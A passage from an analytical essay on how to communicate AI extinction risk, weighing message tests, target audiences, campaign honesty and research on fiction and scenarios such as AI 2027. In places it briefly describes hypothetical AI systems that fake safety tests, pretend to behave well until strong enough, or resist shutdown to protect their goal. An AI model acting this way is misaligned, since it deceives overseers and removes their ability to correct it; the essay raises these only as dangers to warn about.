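A message with a low average score can also have a small group of enthusiasts. If a fifth of respondents find it extremely moving and the rest dislike it, a protest group would still be delighted to recruit even a hundredth of that fifth. These enthusiasts matter less for winning elections, where a campaign must avoid putting off the majority.

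Trippenbach and colleagues wrote the messages they tested and work for organisations that would run or advise on the campaigns they recommend. The result may still be right, and MIRI had just as much at stake when it judged its own book. It would be worth having someone without a stake repeat the test with extinction messages written by people who believe them.

Research on climate change has already used a better design. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) describes a study that randomly assigned 31,324 Americans to short exercises based on 17 approaches, to test which ones led to collective action. As the headline suggests, positive messages did well. That should worry both camps in the argument about AI, since job losses are also bad news to open with. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of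 AI* (2026) likewise advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm and explain how people can design AI to serve the public.

### The two audiences they recommend

Trippenbach and colleagues propose trying to win over particular groups rather than the whole public. They used the five-country survey to look for groups that worried about AI and tended to take part in politics. Respondents had placed themselves between pairs of opposing statements on 15 subjects. The researchers combined answers that tended to go together, then used a statistical model to sort people with similar answers into 20 segments. Five segments looked promising, and the paper concentrates on two of them.

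Tech-Positive Urbanites number about 20 million people across the five countries. Most are well-educated office workers, often in technical jobs, who follow the news and join protests more than other people in their countries do. They use AI a lot and trust it more than the average person, but they are twice as likely to say it could soon do almost everything in their job. World Guardians are a larger group, at about 31 million, and are somewhat older, richer and more progressive. They vote, sign petitions and worry about the wider world, including climate change and the use of AI in war. They don't feel their own jobs are in much danger, but 60% think there is too little regulation of AI, the highest share of any segment.

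These are sensible people to approach, perhaps simply because people who already vote, protest and sign petitions are easier to mobilise on any subject. The message test was a separate survey that broke down its results by characteristics such as age, sex and past vote, not by these segments, so nobody knows whether World Guardians would prefer the jobs message. Going by the description, they might be more open than most to a message about existential risk, since they already worry about dangers to society as a whole.

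### A British trial with a different winner

In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a trial that avoids some of these weaknesses. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, an appeal on the research-funding website Manifund, the Lab had proposed to randomly assign people to messages about different harms and measure both what they said they would do and what they then did, such as signing a petition.

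*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post by a founder of technology companies, summarises a preregistered trial in which 3,467 British adults each read about one of several harms. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers scaled the other scores against it, so 14 probably doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act.

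Extinction came last in both countries, under two quite different methods, which is the best evidence so far against opening with it, at least for campaigns that want ordinary people to do something soon. The results for jobs are less consistent. Jobs came first in America but well behind the leader in Britain, which was environmental harm, a subject the American survey hadn't included. The difference could come from the countries, the methods or the wordings. It also fits what the American focus groups said about jobs, that people can worry about something without thinking politics will fix it. The British trial didn't test children as a separate subject, so it can't confirm or contradict their high score in America.

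More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is far more useful to know than what they said they would do. But the figure combines all the participants, so we can't tell from it whether those who had read about extinction signed less often than the others.

The trial also found that people who were willing to act, unlike those who were only worried, felt that the harm was happening now, were concerned for others and were angry. No other emotion predicted action. This is only a correlation, and people who are quick to protest may also be quick to anger. If anger does cause action, an extinction message could use it by describing executives who publicly put the odds of disaster at one in ten and carry on building. That is more likely to make listeners angry than a description of a distant catastrophe. Neither test is reported to have tried such a message.

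Extinction may not have to be abstract. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one of several stories about harm from AI. All the stories raised concern, but those about an individual victim raised it more than those that gave statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. Extinction has no single victim, but a writer could describe what it would mean for one family. According to one account of the British trial, reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. If so, people may need to see how a catastrophe could happen before it worries them.

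*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* adds a comparison of two real campaigns. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI, held its largest protest in London in February 2026, and about 300 people came. Around the same time, a petition in one small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. The contrast is striking but not quite fair, because signing a petition is easier than travelling to a march, and residents who oppose a building can hope to win within months. The paper also cites Seismic for a fall in concern about loss of control from 67% to 36% in two years, but Trippenbach and colleagues, two of them from Seismic, describe that concern as steady at about 60%. The figures may come from differently worded questions, but advocates shouldn't quote the steeper fall until someone has explained the difference.

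### Winning the wrong laws

A successful campaign about jobs or children might do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. Parliament could ban companion chatbots for under-18s and pay for retraining while companies went on building superintelligence. A reader commenting on the news site Transformer argued that losing control of AI is not an extension of losing jobs to it, because loss of control involves a system acting against the people who oversee it. A company could make its chatbot safe for children and still lose control of a far more capable system.

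Trippenbach and colleagues expect some campaigns to stall at parental controls or content warnings, which might calm the public without giving regulators new powers. But they hope different worries will add up, as air quality, biodiversity and energy security came together as "the environment". Outrage over teenage suicides, for example, could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability for companies and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could then apply the same powers to more serious dangers. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* draws a similar lesson from climate campaigns, which made a global problem tangible by linking it to immediate harms such as traffic pollution.

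Some laws have grown in this way. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died and her father spoke out about the posts Instagram had shown her, British politicians gradually stopped treating harmful content as a matter for individual families and began asking how companies designed their platforms. The resulting Online Safety Act gave the regulator Ofcom powers that it can extend without a new law, and the government later broadened the act to cover AI chatbots. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that the act has survived a court challenge, half a million signatures for its repeal and widespread mockery because voters in every party care about children's safety. A law that protects people from extinction would need to be at least as hard to repeal.

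But the act remains a law about online content and services, and Britain's separate AI bill has stalled. California is an even less encouraging example for this strategy. In 2025 its legislature passed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, and SB 53, which requires the leading AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Legislators wrote SB 53 as a separate law rather than expanding the chatbot law, and they did so without a mass movement behind them, a year after the governor had vetoed SB 1047. In July 2026 Illinois went further with a law, passed almost unanimously, that requires annual independent audits.

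Public anger about harm to children can clearly produce laws to protect them, and legislators can pass modest laws about catastrophic risk when asked. But nobody has yet shown that anger about children leads to laws about catastrophe. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* calls this link the least proven part of the argument, and adds that safer products for children would be worth having anyway. That is true, but it won't satisfy a donor who gave money to prevent extinction.

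Campaigners can improve their chances by choosing demands that address both present harms and existential risk. An age limit on chatbots does nothing about superintelligence, but a requirement that outsiders test every new model before release could help with both, provided that the tests look for deception and attempts to evade control as well as bad advice to teenagers. Getting that clause into the bill will usually take a specialist who has spoken to legislators about the gravest risks. The same post credits ControlAI, a campaign group with three full-time staff, with persuading more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures by talking about extinction directly. The post supports continuing such work and objects only to using the same message on the general public.

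### Whether it is honest to begin elsewhere

Another objection is that this approach lacks candour. Campaigners who worry most about extinction but talk to the public about jobs let people believe that jobs are their main concern. MIRI thinks audiences notice this sort of thing. Even if they don't, Trippenbach and colleagues have published the strategy under their own names, so a hostile lobbyist could quote it. Parents who joined a campaign to protect their children might then feel used.

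The charge is unfair to many campaigners, who worry about jobs and children as well as extinction and are free to start with whichever they like. Leaving extinction out altogether is harder to defend. Trippenbach and colleagues ask communicators to present each everyday harm as a sign that AI needs better regulation in general, but this connects jobs to regulation, not to extinction. A supporter could follow such a campaign to the end without learning what its organisers feared most. Organisers can avoid this by saying early on that the group also worries about worse things, including extinction, and that members don't have to share these worries.

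Some potential allies reject the argument that AI could cause extinction. One reader who commented on *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* thinks the argument is wrong and helps AI companies advertise their products. This reader would not join a movement devoted only to extinction but would join one that dealt with visible harms. An open coalition could include this person without deceiving anyone, and it could push for audits, liability and incident reports, which is most of what the moderates want. It would probably break up if its leaders asked for a worldwide halt to superintelligence, because people who joined to protect their jobs would have no reason to support one. MIRI would still have to persuade them that the danger of extinction is real.

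## The case for fiction and scenarios

Much of fiction's appeal for people who want the public to know about existential risk is that it can reach those who may never read an argument about superintelligence. A parent who joins a campaign to make chatbots safe for children, for example, might watch a thriller about it. Advocates also hope a story will persuade her more than an essay would, because someone absorbed in a story has less attention left for objections.

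### How stories change beliefs

Psychologists call this absorption narrative transportation. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, define it as a state in which attention, mental imagery and feelings focus on the events of a story, making facts that contradict it harder to recall. In three of their four experiments, people read "Murder at the Mall", a true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death, then rated 15 statements such as "The narrative affected me emotionally". More absorbed readers held beliefs closer to those the story implied and noticed fewer false notes in it.

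People who already agree with a story might find it more absorbing, which would produce the same pattern. So in their fourth experiment, with 258 people and a different story, Green and Brock used reading instructions to change how absorbed people became. Less absorbed readers ended up with beliefs less like the story's. Telling people that a story was fact or fiction generally made no difference.

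Green and Brock suggest that disbelieving takes effort, and that absorbed readers don't want to interrupt the story to do it. Events in a story can also feel like first-hand experience, which shapes attitudes strongly, and readers come to care what the characters think. Green and Appel (2024) review later research in *Narrative Transportation*. When people identify with a character, they temporarily take on that character's perspective and goals. In one study of African Americans, a narrator who was at first sceptical of the COVID-19 vaccine and then changed her mind was more persuasive than one who had favoured it all along. A film about AI might therefore be more persuasive with an engineer who at first dismisses the danger and later changes her mind than with a character who believes in it from the start.

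People also understand and remember stories more easily than explanatory texts. They are more likely to believe a claim in a story if it affects later events in the plot, and this advantage lasted two weeks in one experiment. A speech about deceptive AI would probably be less convincing than a scene in which engineers trust a safety test that the system has learned to fake, and are harmed as a result.

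But stories also make people pay less attention to arguments. According to research that Green and Appel cite, this helps persuasion when the arguments are weak, while strong arguments may do better stated plainly. If the case for AI risk is as strong as its confident advocates believe, fiction is mainly useful for reaching people who would not otherwise hear it.

### How much stories persuade

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 experiments on radio, television and film, with 24,380 participants. In 63 of them, researchers compared people who had heard or watched a story with people who had received no message or an unrelated one. On average, the story moved people 0.24 standard deviations towards its message, enough to move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about its 59th percentile. The effect was 0.32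 on beliefs, 0.28 on attitudes and 0.21 on behaviour.

Those are respectable effects for persuasion, but in field experiments, which are closer to ordinary viewing, the average fell to 0.11 and was not clearly above zero. Only four studies measured how important people considered an issue, which is close to what salience means here. Their average effect was 0.16, with a margin of error from −0.13 to 0.46, so a story might raise salience considerably or not at all. Across the collection, effects measured after a delay were about as large as immediate ones, but the effect shrank in nearly every study that followed the same people over time.

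Rahmani and colleagues found 14 comparisons between a story and the same content presented without one. The stories were more effective by 0.23 on average, but the results varied so much that the true difference could be zero. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) found a smaller but clearer advantage of 0.14 immediately and 0.16 at follow-ups of up to six months. Stories did better on attitudes, intentions and later behaviour, but not on beliefs. For fictional stories alone, the later advantage was 0.08 and not clearly above zero. Almost all of these studies were about health.

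Stories' lack of an advantage in changing beliefs matters for anyone who shares MIRI's aim of convincing people that superintelligence would kill them. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, another meta-analysis of health research, recommends using statistics to influence beliefs and attitudes, and stories to influence intentions. The medium may matter too. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) found that audio and video stories had a significant effect, while printed ones did not.

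Rahmani and colleagues suspect that the main advantage of stories is the size and variety of the audience they attract. That's a reasonable guess, since participants in several studies enjoyed the story more than the plain version. It's also the strongest practical argument for fiction, but researchers have barely tested it. None of the 77 experiments compared a story with a plain version while letting people decline to watch.

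### Showing a mind unlike ours

AI is especially hard to explain because people naturally imagine other minds as human. Even if a lecturer says that an AI system may think in an alien way, the audience will still picture a person. *AI Fables*, a post by a fiction writer, argues that a story can show humans encountering such a mind, which gives readers an intuition as well as a fact. The writer dislikes propaganda and wants stories to convey small ideas that help readers reach their own conclusions, rather than deliver conclusions such as "safety research is good". One such idea is that a system could behave well only until it is strong enough to stop pretending.

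One reply to the post shows how this can work by quoting a scene from *Soul Bound*, an online novel. A singer asks a genie for a tasty sausage, and it kills her image with a sausage through the head. She rewords the wish several times, and whole cities die under falling sausages. Eventually she realizes that she will never close every loophole and asks the genie to learn what she would approve of. Watching each new wording fail is more convincing to the reader than being told that instructions are hard to write.

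Another commenter, who used to write genie stories, now thinks they are misleading. The genie does exactly what people ask, so the story suggests that the only problem is asking for the right thing. Developers of modern AI can't reliably give a system any particular goal, and the commenter doubts that they could give one to a superintelligence. Someone else replied that this may become possible, and then the wording of the wish would matter a lot. *AI Fables* asks for new stories about systems that learn the wrong goal during training, because the old tales of genies and golems don't cover this.

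Max Harms, whose novels include *Crystal Society* and *Red Heart*, thinks almost no stories are grounded in AI as it now exists. He complains that most recent fiction treats an AI as a slightly weird human. The narrator of *Crystal Society* is one of several artificial minds that share a robot's body, each with its own purpose. A reader who identifies with this narrator spends hours wanting what it wants, which is hard to achieve in an essay.

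### Novels that brought people into the field

Several people have told Harms that *Crystal Society* alerted them to the risks of AI and changed their lives. One reader writes that the trilogy it belongs to was a major reason they became concerned, because it explained a few key ideas and led them to the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. There is more testimony of this kind about *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a free online novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which Harry applies scientific reasoning to magic. The novel is mostly not about AI, but many readers went on to read Yudkowsky's writing about AI. Harms names the AI researchers Neel Nanda, Alex Turner and Mihály Bárász among the people it helped bring into work on existential risk.

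At a 2014 reunion of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, some attendees looked for questions that would divide the group in two. According to a reply to Harms's essay, the first question that split it in half was whether people were there because of *Methods of Rationality*.

This shows that the novel mattered to many people who joined, but not how it affected everyone who read it. Suppose 10,000 people read a novel about AI. Fifty go on to work on the risk, while 500 find the book preachy and decide that the subject is for cranks. A reunion will include some of the 50 and none of the 500, and the 500 won't write to tell the author that the book changed their lives. Some of the 50 might have found the field without the book. Harms himself came to the field through Yudkowsky's technical work, and he doubts the common claim that the novel did more for the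 community than Yudkowsky's essays.

How much the 500 matter depends on how the outreach is meant to reduce risk. A campaign to recruit researchers loses little by putting off readers who would never have become researchers, and 50 recruits would be an excellent result in such a small field. If the campaign needs votes, however, 500 people who now dismiss the subject outweigh 50 who care about it. Advocates can therefore cite these novels as evidence that fiction recruits specialists, but they have no comparable evidence that it wins over the public.

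### *The Day After*

For evidence about the public, advocates usually cite *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest that ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983. *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million, while *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) says over 80 million. The producer David Craig, who has written a book crediting the film with helping to end the Cold War, says in GBH's *Forty Years After 'The Day After'* (2023) that it reached more people than news programmes about the arms race.

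Its makers tried to keep that audience by calling the film apolitical and setting it among ordinary families rather than in the president's bunker. When the Defense Department insisted that the script blame the Soviet Union for the war, they went without its help. They also dropped a reference to American missiles in Europe. But the nuclear freeze movement, which wanted to stop the build-up of nuclear weapons, obtained advance copies and organised viewing parties.

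Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film was broadcast and again afterwards. They found a substantial effect on the salience of nuclear war, and people were more likely to say they would take part in activities against it, especially if they had watched the film. But people felt less able to do anything useful. They also thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war, and fewer of them wanted to survive one.

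Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the controversy around it, and they may be right, because newspapers had discussed it for weeks. But Soviet negotiators walked out of missile talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast, which could also have contributed, and a survey of this kind cannot separate the effects of the two events.

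*The Day After* had little effect on opinion about a nuclear freeze, according to Overpeck, but it led many Americans to get involved in the debate. Opinion had little room to shift, since as many as eight in ten people already supported a freeze in 1982, and hundreds of thousands had marched in New York that June. Powell, in a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, found that the feeling that nuclear war was imminent had peaked in 1982 and did not rise after the film. The film is therefore poor evidence that fiction can convince a sceptical public, though it does suggest that fiction can stir people who are already worried. That may be what AI campaigners need, since polls show that many people are concerned about AI but few see it as a priority. But the freeze movement already had local groups and a simple demand when the film came out.

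The audience's loss of confidence is a warning for anyone planning a similar film about AI, because people who feel helpless have little reason to call a legislator. One remedy might be to show characters doing something about the danger. Damon Sasi, who helped develop the ideas in *AI Fables*, would like to read about someone who works on a threat to the world while leading a mostly normal life among people who find the worry strange. Such a character could show readers how to live with the problem and still act. According to Green and Appel, watching a character struggle and then succeed can make people more confident that they can change too.

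The film clearly moved Ronald Reagan, but his diary doesn't support advocates' claim that it changed his mind. He saw it before the broadcast and wrote that it was "very effective and left me greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles. But in the same diary entry, which Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers* quotes at length, he also wrote that America must do all it can "to have a deterrent" and prevent nuclear war, which was already his policy. He had worried about nuclear war since at least his 1980 campaign, and he had announced his plan for a missile defence system months before he saw the film.

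*WarGames*, another film from 1983, is a better example of fiction influencing a president. After watching a teenage hacker nearly start a world war in the film, Reagan ordered a review of whether this could happen. Harms says the answer was that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought, and new federal rules on computer security followed. The film raised a question that officials could investigate and act on. A film about AI might influence a government more if it left a minister with a question like that, such as whether anyone outside the company has tested a new model.

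*The Day After* may also be a poor precedent for AI because, as Trippenbach and colleagues point out, its audience already knew about Hiroshima and wartime bombing. Research on transportation, or absorption in a story, gives this objection some support. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, 152 students read about a gay man at his college fraternity's reunion, and those who already knew something about the story's themes were more absorbed in it. Green and Appel add that a story tends to bring back personal memories that agree with it and reinforce its message, while experience that contradicts the story can make people more critical and less absorbed.

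There has been no AI catastrophe on the scale of Hiroshima, and most people remember AI as a chatbot that helped with a letter or a recipe. That memory may make it harder to believe a story in which such a system turns on its users. A writer can use it by starting with the helpful assistant and letting the audience discover, along with the characters, why it has been so helpful.

### Novels, explanatory films and dated scenarios

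A writer who wants to entertain has to put the plot first, even if this leaves gaps in the argument. People with no interest in policy can enjoy both *WarGames* and *Crystal Society*. Stories written to entertain need not be less persuasive. Rahmani and colleagues found almost identical average effects for stories made mainly to entertain (0.24) and stories made to educate or persuade (0.23), although the two groups mostly dealt with different subjects. But good fiction is hard to write, and nobody can plan a hit. One of Harms's readers points out that bad fiction is excruciating, whereas almost any educated person can write a readable essay.

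*Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film that Suzy Shepherd released in 2024, is much more direct. A group of television writers has to make a superintelligent AI the villain of their next season. They keep suggesting ways for the heroes to win, and a new colleague who knows the subject keeps explaining why these would fail. The characters raise the audience's own objections, with humor. The film won a $20,000 prize and has had about half a million views. It makes its case mostly through dialogue, and Green and Appel think that stories of this type may persuade more through ordinary reasoning than through transportation (absorption in the story). *Writing Doom* may therefore persuade much as an entertaining essay would, which suits anyone who thinks the argument is strong.

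*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario, an invented but reasoned account of how events could unfold. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with four co-authors. They started from the present and worked forward one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies during a crisis, and comments from more than 100 people. One co-author, the blogger Scott Alexander, rewrote the text to make it more engaging. In the first ending they wrote, an American company races a Chinese rival and AI wipes out humanity. They then added a more hopeful ending in which the company slows down in time.

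*AI 2027* could have presented the same views as an essay, but an essay can claim that AI will speed up its own development without saying who notices, what the president hears or how China responds. Writing out the whole sequence meant having to address such questions. The dates also let critics say exactly where they disagree and let everyone check later who was right. The story form seems to have helped it reach readers, too. Harms has met many laypeople who finished it but would never have been motivated to read a technical paper half as long. It also reached J.D. Vance, and a video based on it later brought the story to people who hadn't read it.

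The detail that makes a scenario convincing also makes it less likely to come true. If a story depends on ten developments and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Yet people often find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, and Harms lists this mistake among the reasons fiction persuades. AI 2027 is named after the year its authors considered the single most likely for the decisive events, but most of them thought a later date more likely than not. A reader who takes the title as a firm prediction may dismiss the whole argument if those events don't happen that year. Publishing several scenarios with different dates could reduce that risk, but the story would be less memorable.

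*AI 2027* is probably most useful to people who may one day have to make the decisions it describes. Its two endings follow from different choices about whether to slow down while a Chinese competitor is close behind, a question Vance could not answer.

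## The case against fiction, and what experiments on stories show

Critics of fiction fear that audiences will associate any warning about AI with films like *The Terminator* and take it no more seriously than they take the films. In that series, a military computer system called Skynet becomes conscious, starts a nuclear war and sends armed robots after the survivors. Most people have seen a film about AI. In a 2016 CBS News survey cited in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), only 19% of respondents had seen none of the films listed.

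### The *Terminator* association

Emilia Javorsky directs the Futures programme at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from technology. She recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that when the institute began to talk about AI risk, "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in ...". The press added the robots even though the institute was issuing warnings rather than telling stories, so advocates can't escape the association just by avoiding fiction. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that even experts use fictional examples because history offers almost no cases of a new technology threatening to end the world.

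People seem to think of *The Terminator* mostly when someone raises the possibility of an AI catastrophe, which is when an advocate most needs to sound serious. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) asked a representative sample of 1,936 Americans in March 2020 for the first thing that came to mind about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction, and only 35 people named the Terminator or Skynet, while 554 mentioned robots. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) asked 60 university students in Budapest to imagine a very negative future involving AI, and *The Terminator* was the first image for many of them. The two groups also differ in age and country, so the comparison is only suggestive.

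However, people can think of a film without dismissing the speaker. In the American survey, people who mentioned science fiction were neither more nor less favourable to AI than other respondents. Brewer and colleagues also describe an experiment, which several of them published in 2021, that resembles the institute's problem with press pictures. Participants saw AI presented either as a source of progress or as a danger that could get out of control, with a picture of either a menacing machine such as Skynet or a friendly robot. Support for AI was lowest among those who saw the warning with a menacing picture. By that measure, the picture helped the warning. But support for AI doesn't measure what people think of the speaker, and a minister could become more hostile to AI while still thinking that the person who warned her was a crank.

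Campaigners against autonomous weapons deliberately invite comparisons with science fiction by calling them "killer robots". Their opponents accuse them of using Hollywood to scare the public. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, writing for Good Authority, describe a test of this charge on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They varied whether the survey called the weapons "killer robots". They also varied the order of the questions, so that half the sample said which science fiction films they had seen before answering questions about the weapons, and the other half did so afterwards. Neither the name nor the order changed opinion overall. But heavy viewers of science fiction opposed the weapons more than others did, especially when the questions about films came first.

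Carpenter also reports that the name "killer robots" does seem to affect media coverage of the campaign. If the same is true of AI risk, the Terminator is a bigger problem with editors than with the public. The parallel isn't exact, because most Americans already opposed autonomous weapons, whatever they were called. Someone who has never considered extinction from AI has no such opinion and may be more likely to laugh.

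### What viewers learn about AI

Even people who take a film seriously can learn the wrong thing from it. *Position* (2024), a paper that criticises exaggerated claims about AI, cites a study of the 134 highest-rated science fiction films on IMDB. Of the 108 AI robots in the study, 74 were human-shaped, and 68 of those could interact with people at an almost human level. In a common plot, a self-aware machine wants to survive, humans treat it as inferior, and the conflict grows until the machine threatens humanity.

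The argument for existential risk requires only a very capable system with the wrong goal. The system doesn't have to be a robot, hate people or be conscious. Films are partly right about the desire to survive, because such a system would resist being switched off, but it would do so to protect its goal and need not fear death. A viewer who thinks the danger begins when a machine becomes conscious will feel safe as soon as an engineer assures her that it isn't.

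Happy endings mislead people too. In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes Nick Bostrom, who asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. Bostrom thinks this may be much more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. Audiences who are used to a last-minute victory may suppose that people could fight back after losing control of AI. MIRI thinks nobody could, so it wants governments to act before that happens.

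These are faults of particular films, and a better film could presumably teach better lessons. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) notes that most essayists who discuss the risks of superintelligence explicitly reject the idea of a robot uprising, and it counts *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Ex Machina* among the subtler portrayals. Markus Appel, who co-wrote the review of research on absorption in stories, also worked on an experiment in which people watched either a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role or an unrelated film. Those who saw the robot came away with a clearer understanding of humanoid robots. This effect could help writers equally whether or not they get the argument right, although people can feel that they understand a machine better even when they are wrong about it.

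Viewers also correct for exaggeration. Vicsek and Pinter report that the students in Budapest did not usually treat films as predictions, but expected less extreme versions of the same problems. That is a sensible way to watch science fiction, but it makes it harder to warn people of extinction through film. A viewer who scales down a film about mass unemployment still expects some unemployment, but if she scales down a film about the end of humanity, she expects some accidents and no existential risk.

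The same students struggled to describe a good future with AI. Their accounts of disaster were vivid and often came straight from films, but their hopes were brief and abstract. The Future of Life Institute has responded by sponsoring competitions for stories in which AI benefits people. Such stories convey little about the risk unless they also show how people avoided it. A story about a society that managed to control AI might be more useful to advocates than another about a society destroyed by it, because it would give worried viewers something to ask for.

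### Reasoning from things that never happened

Yudkowsky wrote his essay before the novel that later drew many people into the field. He says that more than half the time when he brought up advanced AI, people first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. They would ask whether building a very smart AI hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if citing a historical precedent, even though they didn't believe the films were true.

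Yudkowsky caught himself doing this too. In a discussion about whether connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, someone mentioned a character in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* who had this technology and didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware. Then he realised that he was using details about a fictional character to argue about the real future.

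Part of the trouble with fiction is that a novelist has to choose one version of events, while a forecaster can put 30% on one possibility and 45% on another. Yudkowsky parodies the alternative with an explorer who enters an alien spacecraft holding a titanium sword, a crowbar or a mysterious black disc, each with its own probability. Readers tend to discuss the one future the author chose out of an enormous number. They ask whether AI will really put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, before anyone has given them a reason to single out this possibility. They overlook how many kinds of mind an AI could have, and how much depends on the way developers build the first one.

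This objection applies equally to stories that advocates like. *AI 2027* is no more evidence that a race with China will end in extinction than *The Terminator* is that machines will rebel. An AI company could commission an equally moving film about a kindly superintelligence. In *Communicating risk in human-wildlife interactions*, Guenther and Shanahan tested stories during an Australian dispute over flying foxes, a kind of large bat. They found that stories with characters won more support than plain descriptions for several policies, including legal protection for the bats and relocating them. Storytelling could therefore have helped a campaign to protect the bats where they were or one to move them away.

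Fiction can still be a good source of questions. The mistake Yudkowsky describes happens when people take the answers from it too. *WarGames* prompted Ronald Reagan to ask about computer security, but people who knew how the computers worked answered him. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that Hollywood had chosen the question, and that a worse film would have sent officials to investigate something silly. But newspaper stories and constituents' letters also raise questions for officials, and bad ones can waste their time in the same way.

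### Ten steps at 80%

Detail makes this mistake more tempting. A scenario with ten steps, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, has only about an 11% chance of coming true in full. For an even chance, each step would have to be about 93% likely.

Readers don't usually multiply the probabilities of a story's steps. They find each step likely as they come to it, and may reach the end about 80% confident. Added detail can raise their confidence, because it supplies causes. "An AI system shuts down a national power grid" sounds far-fetched. "An AI system that a utility has told to cut costs shuts down a national power grid during a heatwave" sounds more natural, but it cannot be more probable, since every case of the second is also a case of the first. Psychologists call the error of judging the detailed version more probable the conjunction fallacy.

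People who write scenarios reply that the story illustrates a class of outcomes and doesn't need to come true in detail. A fire drill that imagines a fire in the kitchen is still useful if the real one starts in the basement. The arithmetic partly supports them. Suppose the ending depends on only three of the ten steps, each 80% likely, and the other seven settle matters such as which company is ahead or when a spy steals its software. The probability of the ending is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, and other routes to the same ending would add to that.

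This reply depends on the claim that the other seven steps don't matter, which a plot can't establish. In a story, a stolen file and a change in a system's goals seem equally real. Authors could help by saying which events the ending depends on and arguing for those separately. Critics need to be careful too, because anyone can make a forecast look absurd by splitting it into enough steps and giving each a modest probability. A 1913 forecast of the outbreak of the First World War would have looked absurd if treated this way.

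### One victim or many

The most direct evidence on stories about AI is the three-country experiment in which stories about an individual victim raised concern more than statistics did. The subjects included biased facial recognition, faked videos, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. For each subject, the researchers wrote one version that followed a single person and another that gave the scale of the problem in numbers, keeping length and tone similar. Participants reported their concern about AI risks before and after reading. The difference between the two versions is more informative than the overall rise in concern, because people who answer the same question twice may guess what the researchers hope to find, and both groups had the same chance to guess.

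Most of these harms fall far short of extinction, and several are already happening. The researchers acknowledge that existential risks are harder to present in this way, because they could affect billions of people and have not yet occurred. But the most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was the only one that described a hypothetical future instead of a real case from the news. This is encouraging for writers of fiction, because it means readers can care about one person in an invented future. However, readers already know what poison does to a body, and they have no such picture of superintelligence.

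### Writing oneself into the story

Readers might find a distant danger more real if they were the victim in the story. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on two subjects unrelated to AI risk: cuts to American science funding and a cyberattack on satellites. Participants answered questions about their lives. An AI system used the answers to write the opening of a story in which the event affected them personally, for instance through a 14-month wait to see a specialist because of cuts to medical training. Participants then continued the story for six or seven minutes. Whenever they paused, the system suggested a few more words, which they could accept or ignore.

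The researchers randomly assigned other people to read a ready-made story on the same subject, such as one about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy. A third group used the same writing system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The science experiment had 1,007 participants and the satellite experiment 894. Afterwards, everyone reported how close the issue felt to their own lives and what they thought of policies on it. The results below show how much higher the people who wrote about themselves scored, in standard deviations.

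| Outcome and comparison group | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against the ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, against irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against the ready-made story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against irrelevant writing | 0.10 (not clearly above zero) | 0.67 |

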